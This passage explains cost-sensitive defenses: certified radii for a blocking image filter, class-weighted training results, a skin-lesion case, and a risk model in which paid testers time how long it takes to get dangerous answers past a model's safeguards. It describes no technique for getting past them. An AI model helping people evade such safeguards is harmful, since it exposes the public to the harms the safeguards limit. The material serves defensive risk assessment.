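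Suppose a filter sorts pictures into nudity, violence and permitted, and blocks the first two. With σ = 0.5, a nude picture gets 60% of the votes for nudity, 35% for violence and 5% for permitted. The ordinary certified radius is 0.16. But the filter blocks the picture even if it mistakes nudity for violence, so the only mistake that matters is labelling the picture permitted, and the certified radius for that mistake is 0.47. Both radii come from the same votes, so computing the larger one needs no extra runs of the model.

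Training can increase the protection further. On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues treated every mistake on one vulnerable class as costly and counted how many of its images had a radius above 0.5.

| Training | Images of that class certified | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with noise | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| The same, with more weight on the sensitive class | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Training that also enlarges the radius directly | 54.8% | 67.5% |

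Most of the gain in protection came from the extra weight, which is easy to add to existing training.

A test on photographs of skin lesions shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. Xin and colleagues weighted a missed cancer ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Because most lesions are benign, a classifier trained with one existing method reached 83.1% accuracy while finding only 0.8% of the malignant ones. Their own method reached 83.2% accuracy and found 41.3% of the malignant lesions. That is a large improvement, but the classifier still misses more than half of the cancers and isn't ready for medical use.

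### Losses without a clear price

For some harms, a dollar figure for L would be little more than a guess. Clymer and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the total expected harm instead, and then checking whether a system's safeguards keep the risk below it. They estimate the yearly risk as

$$\text{risk}=a\,D\int_0^{\infty}p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the harm from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. To see how much the AI system adds, they subtract the risk that would exist without it.

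In the formula, safeguards reduce risk by using up attackers' time. To measure this, the company pays testers to try to get dangerous answers and records how long they take, adding a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. Suppose half of the would-be attackers are willing to spend 20 days and the other half 100 days. With unrestricted access to the model, their chances of success are 2% and 20%, or 11% on average. If getting past the safeguards takes half of their time, they get only as far as they would have in 10 and 50 unrestricted days. If their chances of success are then 1% and 6%, the average falls to 3.5%.

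With this approach, harms such as deaths don't have to be converted into money, but somebody still has to choose the limit. The other figures are also hard to estimate, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Cautious estimates make it less likely that a risk is overlooked, but they can also cause false alarms and burden the company unnecessarily.

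Whoever chooses the defense also may not bear the loss from its mistakes. If a platform lets through an intimate picture posted without consent, the person in the picture suffers most of the harm. Wrongly refusing a picture harms the user who sent it. A company that counts only its own expenses will underestimate both harms.

The break-even calculation can help even when people can't agree on a price for the loss, because the defender only needs to know whether the loss is above the threshold. With human reviews included, voting on flagged pictures was worthwhile for losses above about $14, and few people would put the harm from such a picture lower than that. Voting on every picture required a loss of $1,220, which leaves more room for disagreement. That threshold would fall to about $122 if attacks were ten times as common.
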